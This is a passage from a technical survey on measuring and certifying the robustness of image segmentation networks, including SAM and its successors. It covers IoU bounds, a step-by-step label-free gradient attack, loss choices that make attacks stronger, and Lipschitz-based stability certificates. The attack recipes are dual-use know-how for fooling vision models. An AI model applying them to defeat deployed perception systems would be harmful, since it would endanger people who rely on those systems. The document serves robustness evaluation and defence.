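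Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, gives two short proofs. For plain pixel counts, the second goes as follows. Write A △ B for the pixels in exactly one of the sets A and B, so that d(A, B) = |A △ B| / |A ∪ B|. Let N be the number of pixels in at least one of T, P and Q. Dividing by N instead of by a smaller union cannot raise either distance, so

d(T, P) + d(P, Q) ≥ (|T △ P| + |P △ Q|) / N

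Each pixel in T △ Q is also in T △ P or in P △ Q, so the numerator is at least |T △ Q|. Suppose that e further pixels are in P but in neither T nor Q. They count in the numerator too, and N = |T ∪ Q| + e. The right-hand side is then at least

(|T △ Q| + e) / (|T ∪ Q| + e)

Adding the same number to the top and bottom of a fraction that is no larger than 1 cannot lower it, so this is at least d(T, Q). Kosub's result also covers weighted pixels, so the floor still holds if a tester counts some pixels more than others.

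An attack can reach the floor exactly. Suppose a pedestrian has 80 pixels and the clean mask covers all of them plus 20 others, so the clean IoU is 0.8. The attack removes 30 correct pixels from the mask, so the IoU between the attacked and clean masks is 0.7. The attacked mask keeps 50 correct pixels, and its union with the true pedestrian is still 100 pixels. The IoU under attack is therefore 0.5, which equals the floor, 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.

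The bounds still hold after averaging over classes, as long as every average covers the same classes, so we can check the bounds against the universal perturbation that Mopuri and colleagues tested. The last column is the clean mean IoU multiplied by the IoU Ratio.

| Network | Clean mean IoU | Overlap with clean mask | Floor | Ceiling | Mean IoU under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
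| FCN-Alex | 46.2% | 13.4% | 0% | 67.2% | 10.3% |
| DL-VGG | 62.1% | 41.0% | 3.1% | 78.9% | 35.4% |
| FCN-8s-VGG | 65.5% | 45.0% | 10.5% | 79.5% | 39.1% |
| DL-RN101 | 74.9% | 64.4% | 39.3% | 89.5% | 58.6% |

The actual mean IoU of all four networks falls within the range, but the range is too wide to be much use. For the three networks where the floor is above zero, it is at least 19 points below the actual mean IoU. The floor is closer when the mask changes less. For example, under random noise, DL-RN101 has a floor of 66.1% and an actual mean IoU of about 73.4%.

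Low clean IoU is the main obstacle for small classes. Massena and colleagues report that one of their robust networks has a clean IoU of 47.37% for the "person" class on Cityscapes. The floor for that class is above zero only if the IoU between the attacked and clean masks is more than 52.63%.

Researchers in medical imaging often use the Dice score, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), in place of IoU. The floor fails for Dice because 1 − Dice does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Kjos-Hanssen (2021), in *Interpolating between the Jaccard distance and an analogue of the normalized information*, determined which members of a family of overlap measures satisfy the inequality and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Measures that, like IoU and Dice, treat the two sets symmetrically satisfy it only if a parameter β, which controls how much mismatched elements count, is at least 2. β is 2 for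 IoU and 1 for Dice.

His counterexample needs only two elements, which can be treated as pixels. The true object is the left pixel, the clean mask covers both pixels, and the attacked mask covers only the right one. The clean mask has a Dice score of 2/3 with the true object and 2/3 with the attacked mask. Adding these scores and subtracting 1 would give a lower bound of 1/3, but the attacked mask misses the object and scores 0. With IoU, the same calculation gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0, which is a correct lower bound.

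The error is smaller for good masks. With two Dice scores of 0.9, adding them and subtracting 1 gives a floor of 0.80. Suppose the clean mask has 110 pixels, and the truth and the attacked mask each contain 90 of them and no others, with 70 in common. Each has a Dice score of 0.9 with the clean mask, but the Dice score under attack is 140/180, or about 0.78, which is below the floor. Converting each score to IoU with D/(2 − D), applying the floor there, and converting back corrects the error, giving exactly 140/180 in this example.

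### What high stability can hide

Stability most clearly fails to indicate accuracy when a network ignores its input. If the network labels every pixel as road, no perturbation changes its predictions, so its stability is 1 at every budget. Wang and colleagues object to prediction-change measures because a trivial network that always makes the same wrong prediction gets a perfect score.

A theoretical result on robustness also has to exclude the constant predictor. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) considers input spaces in which most points lie close to any set that holds half of the probability, and proves that in a large family of them, small perturbations can change the prediction on 99% of inputs. The result requires that no class makes up more than 99% of the classifier's predictions. This condition rules out the constant predictor,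 whose output no perturbation can change. In these spaces, one way for a classifier to be very stable is therefore to predict the same class for almost every input.

A segmentation model can score well even if its output is nearly constant. The "road everywhere" model in the earlier example has a pixel accuracy of 90% and a stability of 100%, but it finds no pedestrians. IoU with the clean mask does not reveal this failure either. The model's pedestrian mask is empty before and after the attack, and the IoU of two empty sets is 1 if we follow Kosub's convention.

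Ordinary networks have the same problem on a smaller scale, because a wrong prediction that doesn't change under attack still counts as stable. If stability s is higher than clean accuracy a, at least s − a of all pixels are both unchanged and wrong. A network with a = 0.7 and s = 0.95 has stable errors on at least a quarter of the image. When s is lower than a, there may be no stable errors, or every original error may be stable, and stability alone isn't enough to determine which.

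Stability can also understate robustness, because correcting an error lowers it. An attack aimed at the ground truth isn't designed to correct errors, but random noise might correct some, and so might an attack that pushes every pixel away from its clean class. For example, a network with a = 0.7 and s = 0.7 could have an accuracy of 1 after the perturbation if the 30% of pixels that changed were the misclassified ones and all changed to the right class.

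The last failure occurs when a perturbation changes the correct mask. For example, a second endoscope frame might differ from the first by at most 8 steps in every colour value because a faint polyp has come into view. A network that outputs the same mask for both frames has a stability of 1 but has missed the polyp. This is excessive invariance. The FIND-S classifier had the same flaw, since an attacker could turn a negative string into a positive one without changing the classifier's output.

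Now suppose an attacker produced the same second image by adding noise to the first. The patient has no polyp, so the unchanged mask is correct. The pixels are identical in the two cases, so the choice between the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions depends on how the image was produced. Usually, the original labels should be used if an attacker added noise, and the new labels if the scene changed.

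The floor can be extended to perturbations that change the true class of some pixels. If the true class stays the same on a share u of the pixels, accuracy against the new labels is at least a + s + u − 2. With a = 1, s = 1 and u = 0.9, accuracy is 0.9, because the network is wrong on every pixel whose true class changed. A network that is right about both images would have a stability of 0.9, so any higher stability would mean that it had made mistakes.

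### Comparing models

Because of these failures, ranking models by stability can put the worse one first. A network with a = 0.95 and s = 0.80 is 20 points less stable than a constant predictor with a = 0.60 and s = 1. Under attack, however, the network's accuracy is at least 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75, while the constant predictor's stays at 0.60.

Ranking models by clean accuracy can also give the wrong order. If the network's stability were 0.50 instead of 0.80, its accuracy under attack would be between 0.45 and 0.55, and the constant predictor would be more accurate. A tester can be sure that one model is better only if the lowest accuracy it could have under attack is above the highest the other model could have. Both bounds depend on clean accuracy and stability.

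Stability does give one result about accuracy without any labels. Since r is between a + s − 1 and a + 1 − s,

|r − a| ≤ 1 − s

A stability of 0.8 therefore means that the perturbation changed accuracy by at most 20 points. But if the accuracy before the attack, a, is unknown, the accuracy under attack, r, could be anything from 0 to 1, however stable the mask was. To use stability to bound r, a tester has to get a from another source.

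Clean accuracy is usually measured on a labelled test set, so it is known only for images like those in the set. It can also be estimated without labels, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Any error in the estimate carries over in full to the floor. Suppose a network scored 0.95 on clear-weather images and its stability on a foggy street is 0.90. The floor appears to be 0.85, but if the network's clean accuracy in fog is really 0.70, the floor is 0.60, and the stability figure would be the same in both cases.

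## Measuring stability with attacks

Measuring stability under a known perturbation takes two runs of the network, one on the original image and one on the perturbed image. Worst-case stability is much harder to measure, because the tester has to find the perturbation that changes the predicted class of the most pixels. Random noise rarely comes close, so attacks use the network's gradient, which shows how a small change to each colour value would affect the output.

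### A gradient attack without labels

A tester can run the label-free attack that Han and colleagues describe in six steps:

1. Run the network on the clean image x and store the class it predicts at each pixel.
2. Choose a loss L that grows as the output moves away from the stored classes.
3. Start from a small random perturbation δ within the budget ε.
4. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the image, and move every colour value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises L.
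5. Pull back any colour value that has moved by more than ε or has left the valid range.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, run the network on the final image, and count the share of pixels that still have their stored class.

For an ℓ∞ budget, steps 4 and 5 together are

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L))

where Π is the projection back into the budget. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a colour value that starts at 100 and always has a positive gradient goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there. A single step of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Many smaller steps make projected gradient descent (PGD).

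The loss is a proxy for stability because stability has no useful gradient. A tiny change to the image usually doesn't change any pixel's class, so the count in step 6 stays constant until a pixel changes class, then jumps.

As with accuracy, stability measured with an attack is only an upper bound on worst-case stability, so a weak attack makes the model look more stable than it is.

### Why the attack needs a random start

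Step 3 matters when the loss is a distance from the model's own clean output. Suppose that the tester compares logits:

L(δ) = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

∇L(δ) = 2Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(x))

Here J contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every colour value. At δ = 0, the difference in the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero. (A distance can't be negative, so the clean image is a minimum of L.) The sign of zero is zero, so an attack that starts at the clean image never moves, and the tester records a stability of 100% for any network.

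Starting from a random δ fixes this. For small δ, the difference in the bracket is about Jδ, so the gradient is about 2JᵀJδ, which is usually not zero. The starting δ can be small because the sign step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient.

The same problem affects losses on a network's internal features. *Segment (Almost) Nothing* (Croce and Hein, 2023) attacks the embedding, the numbers that SAM's image encoder computes before the model combines them with the user's prompt. The attack maximises the squared distance between the embeddings of the clean and perturbed images, and this distance also has zero gradient at δ = 0.

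A loss on the stored class generally doesn't have this problem. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the network's probability for the reference class, here the stored one. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1 for the stored class and pₖ for the others. Take the earlier pixel with logits of 4.1 for road, 3.9 for pavement and −2.0 for car. The network's probabilities are 0.549, 0.450 and 0.001, so the derivatives are −0.451, 0.450 and 0.001. The first step therefore already pushes towards a lower road logit and a higher pavement logit. If the tester had stored the three probabilities instead of the class "road" and used them as the target, every derivative would be pₖ − pₖ = 0, and the attack would be stuck again.

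### Attacks on SAM

The Segment Anything Model gives each pixel a single value and includes the pixel in the mask if the value is positive. A 2023 attack by Zhang and colleagues pushes these values towards −10, which is typical of pixels outside the mask. This target is fixed, so the gradient at the clean image isn't zero.

They compared the squared distance to −10 with ClipMSE, a version of that loss that ignores pixels already below −10. The plain squared distance would pull those pixels back up. The prompt was a random point in each image, and the ℓ∞ budget was 8/255. The table gives the mean IoU between the clean and attacked masks.

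| Attack | Squared distance | ClipMSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step (FGSM) | 0.487 | 0.481 |
| Ten steps (PGD) | 0.164 | 0.049 |

All four figures are for the same model and budget, so the tenfold range comes entirely from the attack. The lowest is the best available bound. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an average over N image-prompt pairs but don't give N with the results, so its precision is hard to judge.

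An attack can also be weak because it was built for a different prompt from the one being tested. When Zhang and colleagues built the perturbation for one point and tested it on another, the IoU was 0.42. Building it for 400 points at once lowered the IoU to 0.10. Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, similarly used a regular grid of points over a chosen region of the image, then tested a random point in the region on 200 images. At a budget of 2/255, the clean and attacked masks had a mean IoU of 3.0%, compared with 20.6% when they aimed the older attack at the centre of the region. At 8/255, the figures were 1.5% and 4.3%. The older attack wasn't designed for this test, but a tester who used it at 2/255 would have overestimated the overlap by a factor of about seven.

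Han and colleagues show that random noise is a weak test of stability. At a perturbation size of 10/255, the masks predicted under uniform noise had a mean IoU of 87.0% with the clean masks, compared with 0.0% under an attack fitted to a single image. Universal perturbations fell in between. On 100 test images, the mean IoU was 59.5% with the standard method and 15.0% with their own.

Croce and Hein used labels to score their attack, though not in its loss. They took 589 object masks from 100 labelled images in the ADE20K dataset and prompted SAM with a point well inside each object. SAM's mean IoU with the labels was 59.9% on clean images, 16.7% under attacks with a budget of 1/255, and 7.3% at 8/255.

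These figures are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose score starts at 100%. They do limit what the clean-mask score could have been. If T is the labelled mask, P the clean mask and Q the attacked mask, the triangle inequality for IoU gives

IoU(P, Q) ≤ 1 − (IoU(T, P) − IoU(T, Q))

The mean IoU with the clean mask was therefore at most 1 − (0.599 − 0.167), or about 57%, at 1/255 and at most 47% at 8/255. These upper bounds are probably very loose, because Shen and colleagues measured overlaps of a few percent, though on a smaller version of SAM and different images.

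### Later versions of SAM

SAM 2 tracks an object through a video, using the user's prompt in the first frame and a memory of earlier frames. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested existing attacks on SAM and SAM 2 at a budget of 10/255. One of them, DarkSAM, cut SAM's labelled score by 98% of its clean value but SAM 2's by only 22%. They suggest that SAM 2's architecture and training data may make it more robust. But their own attack, which disrupts the memory as well as the current frame, was much more effective than the older ones, so part of SAM 2's apparent robustness was due to unsuitable attacks.

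The same thing happened with SAM 3, which takes a noun phrase as its prompt. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, adapted older attacks to produce one universal perturbation for SAM 3 at 8/255. They scored the results by average precision (AP), which measures how well the predicted masks match labelled objects. SAM 3's AP, averaged over five datasets, was 59.4 on clean images, 59.5 under DarkSAM and 58.5 under the grid attack of Shen and colleagues. Wang, Zhang and Yang's own attack reduced it to 18.7.

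The difference comes partly from how SAM 3 decides which masks to keep. For each candidate mask, it multiplies a confidence score by the probability that the named concept is in the image, then discards the mask if the product is too low. Attacking only the probability left an AP of 57.3, and attacking only the confidence score left 37.5. The full attack starts from a random perturbation and lowers the product of the two. It also shrinks the surviving masks, moves them away from the stored clean masks, and pushes the image features away from their clean values.

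This attack covers only prompts for things that are in the image. If someone asks SAM 3 for a pedestrian on an empty street, the correct mask for the clean image is empty, so there is no mask for the attack to remove. Testing whether a perturbation can make SAM 3 segment a pedestrian who isn't there requires a different loss.

*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* attacks SAM 3 with text, point and box prompts. On videos with text prompts, SAM 3's mean IoU with the labels fell from 68.5% to 0.0%, so the mean IoU between its attacked and clean masks was at most 31.5%. Box prompts were harder to attack. With them, mean IoU with the labels on one video dataset fell from 77.9% to 37.3%, averaged across SAM 3 and two variants.

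The studies differ in what the attack uses and in what they score it against:

| Study | Model | What the attack aims for | Scored against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | SAM | A fixed low value at each pixel | Clean mask |
| Shen and colleagues | SAM | The same, for a grid of points | Clean mask |
| Han and colleagues | SAM | Distance from the clean output, or changed features | Clean mask |
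| Croce and Hein | SAM | Distance from the clean embedding | Labels |
| Zhou and colleagues | SAM 2 | Distance from clean features, object classed as background | Labels |
| Wang and colleagues | SAM 3 | Low scores, distance from clean masks and features | Labels |
| *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks* | SAM 3 | Low detection scores, disrupted memory | Labels |

The three studies of SAM 2 and SAM 3 all compare clean and attacked features or memory during the attack, but they report only scores computed against labels. For these models, the upper limits given above are the closest available substitute for a stability figure.

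### Why cross-entropy makes a weak attack

Cross-entropy summed over all pixels is a poor loss for attacking networks that assign classes, although it is the obvious choice. Croce and colleagues explain that its derivative with respect to the reference class's logit has size 1 − p at each pixel, where p is the probability the network gives that class. This is largest where p is close to 0, at pixels the attack has already flipped. These pixels dominate the summed gradient, so the attack's steps make wrong pixels more wrong instead of flipping new ones. Image classifiers don't have this problem because there is only one decision to flip.

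Croce and colleagues use two remedies. Masked cross-entropy drops every pixel that the attack has already flipped. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions, keeps all the pixels, but its gradient vanishes as p approaches 0. Its derivative has size ½p(1 − p) log((1 + p)/p). The table shows the weight each loss gives to four pixels.

| Probability of the reference class | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
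| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 (confident) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.55 (borderline) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.128 |
| 0.01 (flipped) | 0.99 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 0.001 (flipped) | 0.999 | 0 | 0.003 |

A flipped pixel counts about twice as much as the borderline one under cross-entropy, but less than a fifth as much under Jensen–Shannon. With masking, nothing prevents a pixel from flipping back once it leaves the sum, so the attack may oscillate.

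Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs three attacks of 300 steps each. One uses the Jensen–Shannon loss, another uses masked cross-entropy, and the third uses a version of masked cross-entropy that gives more weight to rare classes. Each attack uses twice the allowed budget for the first 90 steps and one and a half times the budget for the next 90, then projects the perturbation into the true budget for the last 120. This schedule beat both 300 steps at a constant budget and three random restarts of 100 steps in almost every case. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the lowest of the three results on each image.

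*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also chooses pixels by confidence. It starts with correctly classified pixels whose highest probability is below 0.8 and raises this threshold at every step, so the attack spreads from uncertain pixels to more certain ones. At 8/255, the attack brought mean IoU on PASCAL images below 3% within ten steps and beat four other attacks, which did not include SEA.

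### From labels to the clean mask

All these attacks on class-assigning networks used ground truth in both the loss and the score. A tester can replace it with the clean mask, the stored classes that the network predicted on the clean image, which changes the attack slightly. Masked cross-entropy with labels ignores pixels that the network got wrong from the start, but with the clean mask it initially includes every pixel, so the attack also tries to flip the wrong ones, even if that corrects them. The tester would have to compute the weights for rare classes from pixel counts in clean masks. The Jensen–Shannon loss needs the stored class as its target, because using the stored probabilities would make its gradient zero at the clean image.

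Taking the worst result on each image is simple for both stability and pixel accuracy. It is harder for mean IoU pooled over a test set, because the best choice of attack for one image depends on the choices for the others, so Croce and colleagues use an approximate search for that metric.

Published accuracy figures give an upper bound on stability under an attack, which is 1 − (a − r), where a is the clean accuracy and r is the accuracy under attack. The table applies this bound to the robustly trained network from earlier, which had a clean accuracy of 92.7% and was attacked with a budget of 12/255.

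| Attack | Pixel accuracy | Ceiling on stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CosPGD | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 38.6% | 45.9% |
| Masked cross-entropy, rare classes weighted | 36.9% | 44.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| SEA (worst of the previous three) | 28.1% | 35.4% |

Worst-case stability for this network is therefore at most 35.4% on average, and an attack aimed directly at the clean mask might lower it further. The choice of attack matters less at small budgets. At 4/255, the network's accuracy was 89.0% under CosPGD and 88.6% under SEA.

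SEA can also overestimate robustness. All three of its attacks rely on gradients, so a defence that makes the gradients uninformative could defeat them without making the network more stable. Croce and colleagues leave gradient-free attacks to future work.

### Using many attacks

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on every image at a budget of 8/255 and kept the most successful one. The ten included four attacks from an earlier version of SEA and two of their own. They tested 22 networks trained to resist attacks. Every network trained on half clean and half attacked images had almost no robustness by any of the paper's measures, although earlier papers had reported that such networks were robust.

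The table shows some of their results on Cityscapes for three networks with the same architecture. The scores are mean IoU with the labels, computed for each image and then averaged. Half of the training images were attacked for the first network, and all of them were for the other two.

| Attack | DDC-AT | PGD-AT-100 | SegPGD-AT-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.6% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| DAG, small steps | 45.3% | 33.5% | 32.8% |
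| Cosine similarity, Adam | 0.6% | 22.6% | 25.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon, from SEA | 0.7% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Cross-entropy, Adam | 1.1% | 20.7% | 23.1% |
| Worst of all ten | 0.0% | 15.9% | 21.8% |

A different attack is strongest on each network, which is a good reason to run several when measuring stability too. A tester who ran only the DAG attack would have thought that the first network was barely affected. On the third network, the strongest attack is plain cross-entropy, run for 200 steps with the Adam optimiser, which adapts its step sizes. Cross-entropy tends to be weak, but a good optimiser can sometimes make up for it.

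Four of the ten attacks, including two versions of DAG, instead look for the smallest perturbation that does a given amount of damage. ALMAProx, one of the four, looks for the smallest perturbation that makes 99% of pixels wrong. With the clean mask in place of the labels, such an attack gives an upper bound on the stability radius, because the radius can be no larger than the size of any perturbation that changes the required share of pixels.

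### Small objects

Halmosi and colleagues also found that robust networks under attack tend to still segment large objects but miss small ones. In one example, the attack erased the small birds from the mask but left much of a large bird.

They retested the network from the table of stability ceilings at 8/255. Its mean IoU pooled over the PASCAL test images fell from 72.1% to 32.8%, while the average of its per-image mean IoUs fell from 74.1% to 13.2%. Pooling hides images where the attack removed a small object completely. Background pixels also hide damage. On foreground pixels alone, the network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 53.0%.

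Whole-image stability would hide the same losses. Croce and colleagues measured an accuracy of 71.7% for this network at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 92.7%, so its stability under that attack was between 64% and 79%, which would not show that small birds had disappeared. The SAM studies that scored against the clean mask mostly avoid this problem because they compute one IoU for each prompted mask and average them, so a small object counts as much as a large one. For a network that assigns classes, a tester can get a similar effect by attacking and scoring each connected region of the clean mask separately.

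## Certifying stability with Lipschitz networks

An attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case stability, so a lower bound needs a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget. Massena and colleagues get such a proof by using networks whose logits can change only slowly as the image changes. One run on the clean image then gives the lower bound, without labels or an attack.

### From an image budget to a logit budget

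A function f is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if, for any two inputs,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂

The number L is a Lipschitz constant of f. In segmentation, f(x) is the list of logits, one for every class at every pixel. If L = 1 and the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, the whole list moves by at most 0.5, however many pixels the image has.

An attacker with a budget of ε on the image therefore has a budget of at most Lε on the logits. This lets Massena and colleagues replace the search over images with a search over changes α to the logits:

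min stability(f(x + δ)) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε  ≥  min stability(f(x) + α) over ‖α‖ ≤ Lε

The right-hand side is a minimum over every logit change that an attacker could cause and many that no attacker could, so it can't be higher than the true minimum. It is also easy to compute, because it depends on the network only through the clean logits, which the tester already has.

### The cost of changing one pixel

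The margin M of a pixel is the gap between its highest and second-highest logits. To change the pixel's class, α has to close this gap. Lowering the top logit by M would do it, at a cost of M. It is cheaper to lower the top logit by M/2 and raise the runner-up by M/2, which costs

√((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2

Since a perturbation of the image moves the logits by at most L times its own size, changing the pixel takes an image perturbation of at least

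ρ = M / (√2 · L)

Of the two road pixels from the start, the first has logits of 4.1 and 3.9, and the second has logits of 9.0 and 1.0. If L = 1, no perturbation smaller than 0.14 can change the first pixel's predicted class, and none smaller than 5.66 can change the second's.

The margin is not informative without L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of such networks, compares two image classifiers on the same small photograph. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but the margin drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten would multiply both L and every margin by ten, so ρ would stay the same.

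### One budget for all pixels

The attacker has a single budget for the whole mask. Changes to the logits of different pixels involve different entries of α, so their squared norms add up. Changing a group of pixels therefore takes a budget of at least the square root of the sum of the squared lower bounds for the individual pixels.

In his slides, Massena (2026), in *Fast Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, describes this as a knapsack problem, in which someone with limited capacity picks the most valuable set of items. Here each pixel has a cost, ρ², and the capacity is ε². For stability, every pixel is worth the same, which makes the problem easy. The attacker does best by taking the cheapest pixels first:

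1. Compute ρ for every pixel in S from the clean logits.
2. Sort the pixels from the smallest ρ to the largest.
3. Add up ρ² in that order and stop before the total exceeds ε².
4. If N pixels fit, the certified stability is 1 − N/|S|.

The table gives an example with ten pixels and L = 1. The last column is the square root of the running total, which is the smallest budget that could change that pixel and every pixel above it.

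| Margin M | Cost ρ = M/√2 | ρ² | Running total | Budget needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.158 |
| 0.3 | 0.212 | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.265 |
| 0.4 | 0.283 | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.387 |
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.524 |
| 0.6 | 0.424 | 0.180 | 0.455 | 0.675 |
| 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.320 | 0.775 | 0.880 |
| 1.0 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 1.275 | 1.129 |
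| 1.2 | 0.849 | 0.720 | 1.995 | 1.412 |
| 1.5 | 1.061 | 1.125 | 3.120 | 1.766 |

With ε = 0.5, the capacity is 0.25. The first four pixels fit and the fifth doesn't, so certified stability is 60%. If we instead gave each pixel the whole budget of 0.5 separately, six pixels would fit, and the certificate would be only 40%.

The 40% certificate does have the advantage of specifying which pixels it covers. The four with margins of 0.8 or more can't change at this budget. The 60% certificate guarantees only that at least six of the ten stay the same, not which six, because an attacker might spend most of the budget on the pixel with a margin of 0.6 and leave the one with a margin of 0.4 alone.

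On a real image, sharing the budget matters far more. Suppose we want to guarantee that no perturbation with ε = 0.1 can change a fifth of a 1024 × 1024 mask, about 210,000 pixels. If the pixels in the least robust fifth all have the same margin, slightly more than 0.0003 is enough, because the attacker has to split the budget among them. Guaranteeing any one of those pixels separately would require a margin of 0.14, about 460 times as much.

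The advantage is smaller when S is smaller. To guarantee that the same attacker can't erase a pedestrian of 100 pixels, those pixels need margins of about 0.014, which is about 46 times the margin that was enough for the fifth of the mask. High certified stability for a whole image therefore gives little reason to expect the same for a small object in it.

### The budget needed for a given amount of damage

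The last column of the table also gives a lower bound on the stability radius. Changing half of the ten predictions takes a budget of at least 0.524, so this mask has a stability@50 of 0.524. Sorting the pixels once gives the bound for every budget and every amount of damage.

The number of pixels to add up depends on what γ means. Massena and colleagues add up the ⌈γ|S|⌉ pixels that are easiest to change (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). This is correct if γ is the share of predictions that the attacker must change. But if γ is the level that stability must fall below, the attacker must change more than (1 − γ)|S| predictions. In the ten-pixel image, pushing stability below 90% takes two changes and a budget of at least 0.158. Using γ = 0.9 in the paper's count gives nine changes and a budget of 1.412, which would overstate the guarantee about ninefold.

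### Why the bound is pessimistic

The proof allows any logit change with a norm of up to Lε. A real attacker can cause only the changes that some perturbed image produces, and the logits of different pixels depend on the same colour values.

A network with one input value and two pixels illustrates the effect. When the input rises by t, the first pixel's road logit rises by t/2 and its pavement logit falls by t/2. At the second pixel, the road logit falls by t/2 and the pavement logit rises by t/2. Each of the four logits moves by |t|/2, so the list of logits moves by exactly |t| and L = 1. On the clean image, the network labels both pixels as road with a margin of 0.4.

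The attacker has to lower the input by 0.4 to change the first pixel and raise it by 0.4 to change the second. No perturbation can do both, so the worst-case stability at ε = 0.4 is 50%. The certificate's lower bounds on the perturbation needed are 0.4/√2 = 0.283 for each pixel and 0.4 for both. These bounds allow both pixels to change at ε = 0.4, so certified stability is 0%. At ε = 0.3, the attacker can't change either pixel, but certified stability is 50%.

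Large networks have many more such ties. In the coarsest network of Shelhamer and colleagues, a 10 × 10 grid with 21 scores per cell determines every logit in a 500 × 500 image. An attacker can therefore adjust at most 2,100 scores, not the 5.25 million independent logits the proof assumes. Networks that add finer detail are less constrained, but neighbouring pixels still share most of their inputs.

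L is also a single number for all possible images. The network may respond much more weakly around a given image, but the certificate doesn't account for this. Massena and colleagues accept this limitation because the calculation adds almost no time to a run. They suggest that future certificates could use the limited region of the image that each pixel's prediction depends on.

### Certified stability and certified accuracy

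Labels play a small part in certification. To certify pixel accuracy, Massena and colleagues use the same algorithm but set the perturbation needed to make each misclassified pixel wrong to zero, because it is already wrong without an attack.

Suppose that the pixels with margins of 0.3 and 1.0 are wrong, so clean accuracy is 80%. They go into the knapsack with zero weight. The four correct pixels with the smallest margins (0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5) have a total weight of 0.23. Adding the next one would bring the total to 0.41, which is over the limit of 0.25. Six pixels are therefore wrong in the worst case, and certified accuracy is 40%, compared with a certified stability of 60%.

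In general, if a is the clean accuracy, and all three figures refer to the same image, network, budget and set of pixels,

a − (1 − certified stability) ≤ certified accuracy ≤ certified stability

The upper bound holds because letting some pixels use none of the budget can only increase the number that fit. For the lower bound, the correct pixels that fit in the accuracy calculation use the same amount of budget in the stability calculation, so they would fit there too, and there are at most N of them. The pixels that fail are these and the ones that were wrong from the start, so their share is at most (1 − certified stability) + (1 − a).

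The ten-pixel example is exactly at the lower bound, since 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the only wrong pixel had been the one with margin 0.1, certified accuracy would have been 60%, the same as certified stability. An error with a small margin may not add to the count, because that pixel is already among the easiest to flip, but a confident error adds to it unless the budget is large enough to include that pixel.

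True worst-case values needn't follow the upper half of this ordering. Suppose a network labels eight out of ten pixels correctly, and the only change an attacker can cause is to flip four labels at once, correcting both errors and creating two new ones. Worst-case stability is 60%, but accuracy is 80% before and after the attack. Certified accuracy can't exceed certified stability in this way, because its calculation assumes that a perturbation never corrects an error.

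The upper bound is useful for reading published results, which usually give certified accuracy. If a paper reports a certified accuracy of 80%, the network's certified stability is at least 80%. The clean accuracy limits how much higher it can be. With a clean accuracy of 88%, for example, certified stability is between 80% and 92%.

When a model is in use, there are no labels to show which pixels are wrong, so only the stability certificate is available. As Brau and colleagues note for classifiers, this certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct.

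### A certificate for IoU

Certifying the IoU of a class is harder because an attacker can lower it in two ways, by removing correct pixels from the class or by adding wrong ones. Massena and colleagues try every split of the attack budget between the two. For each number of removals, their algorithm removes the pixels that take the least perturbation to change, then uses the rest of the budget to add pixels from outside the class in the same order. The split with the lowest IoU gives the certificate.

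The same search works with the clean mask as the reference instead of labels. In a two-class version of the ten-pixel example, the network labels the pixels with margins of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 as pedestrian, and the budget is still 0.5.

| Pedestrian pixels removed | Background pixels the rest of the budget can add | IoU with the clean mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 4/7 = 0.571 |
| 1 | 3 | 3/7 = 0.429 |
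| 2 | 2 | 2/6 = 0.333 |
| 3 | Over budget | |

The certified IoU is 0.333. Certified stability is 60% for the image and 50% for the four pedestrian pixels, so IoU is the strictest of the three measures here. As before, a tester with labels for a test set could subtract 1 − 0.333 from the clean IoU to get a lower bound on the IoU under attack. Running the search directly on the labels would usually give a tighter bound.

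### Building a network with a known L

A network made of convolutions and common activation functions has a Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is intractable. For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound that is easy to compute. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In an ordinary network, this product is huge, so the certificates are close to zero.

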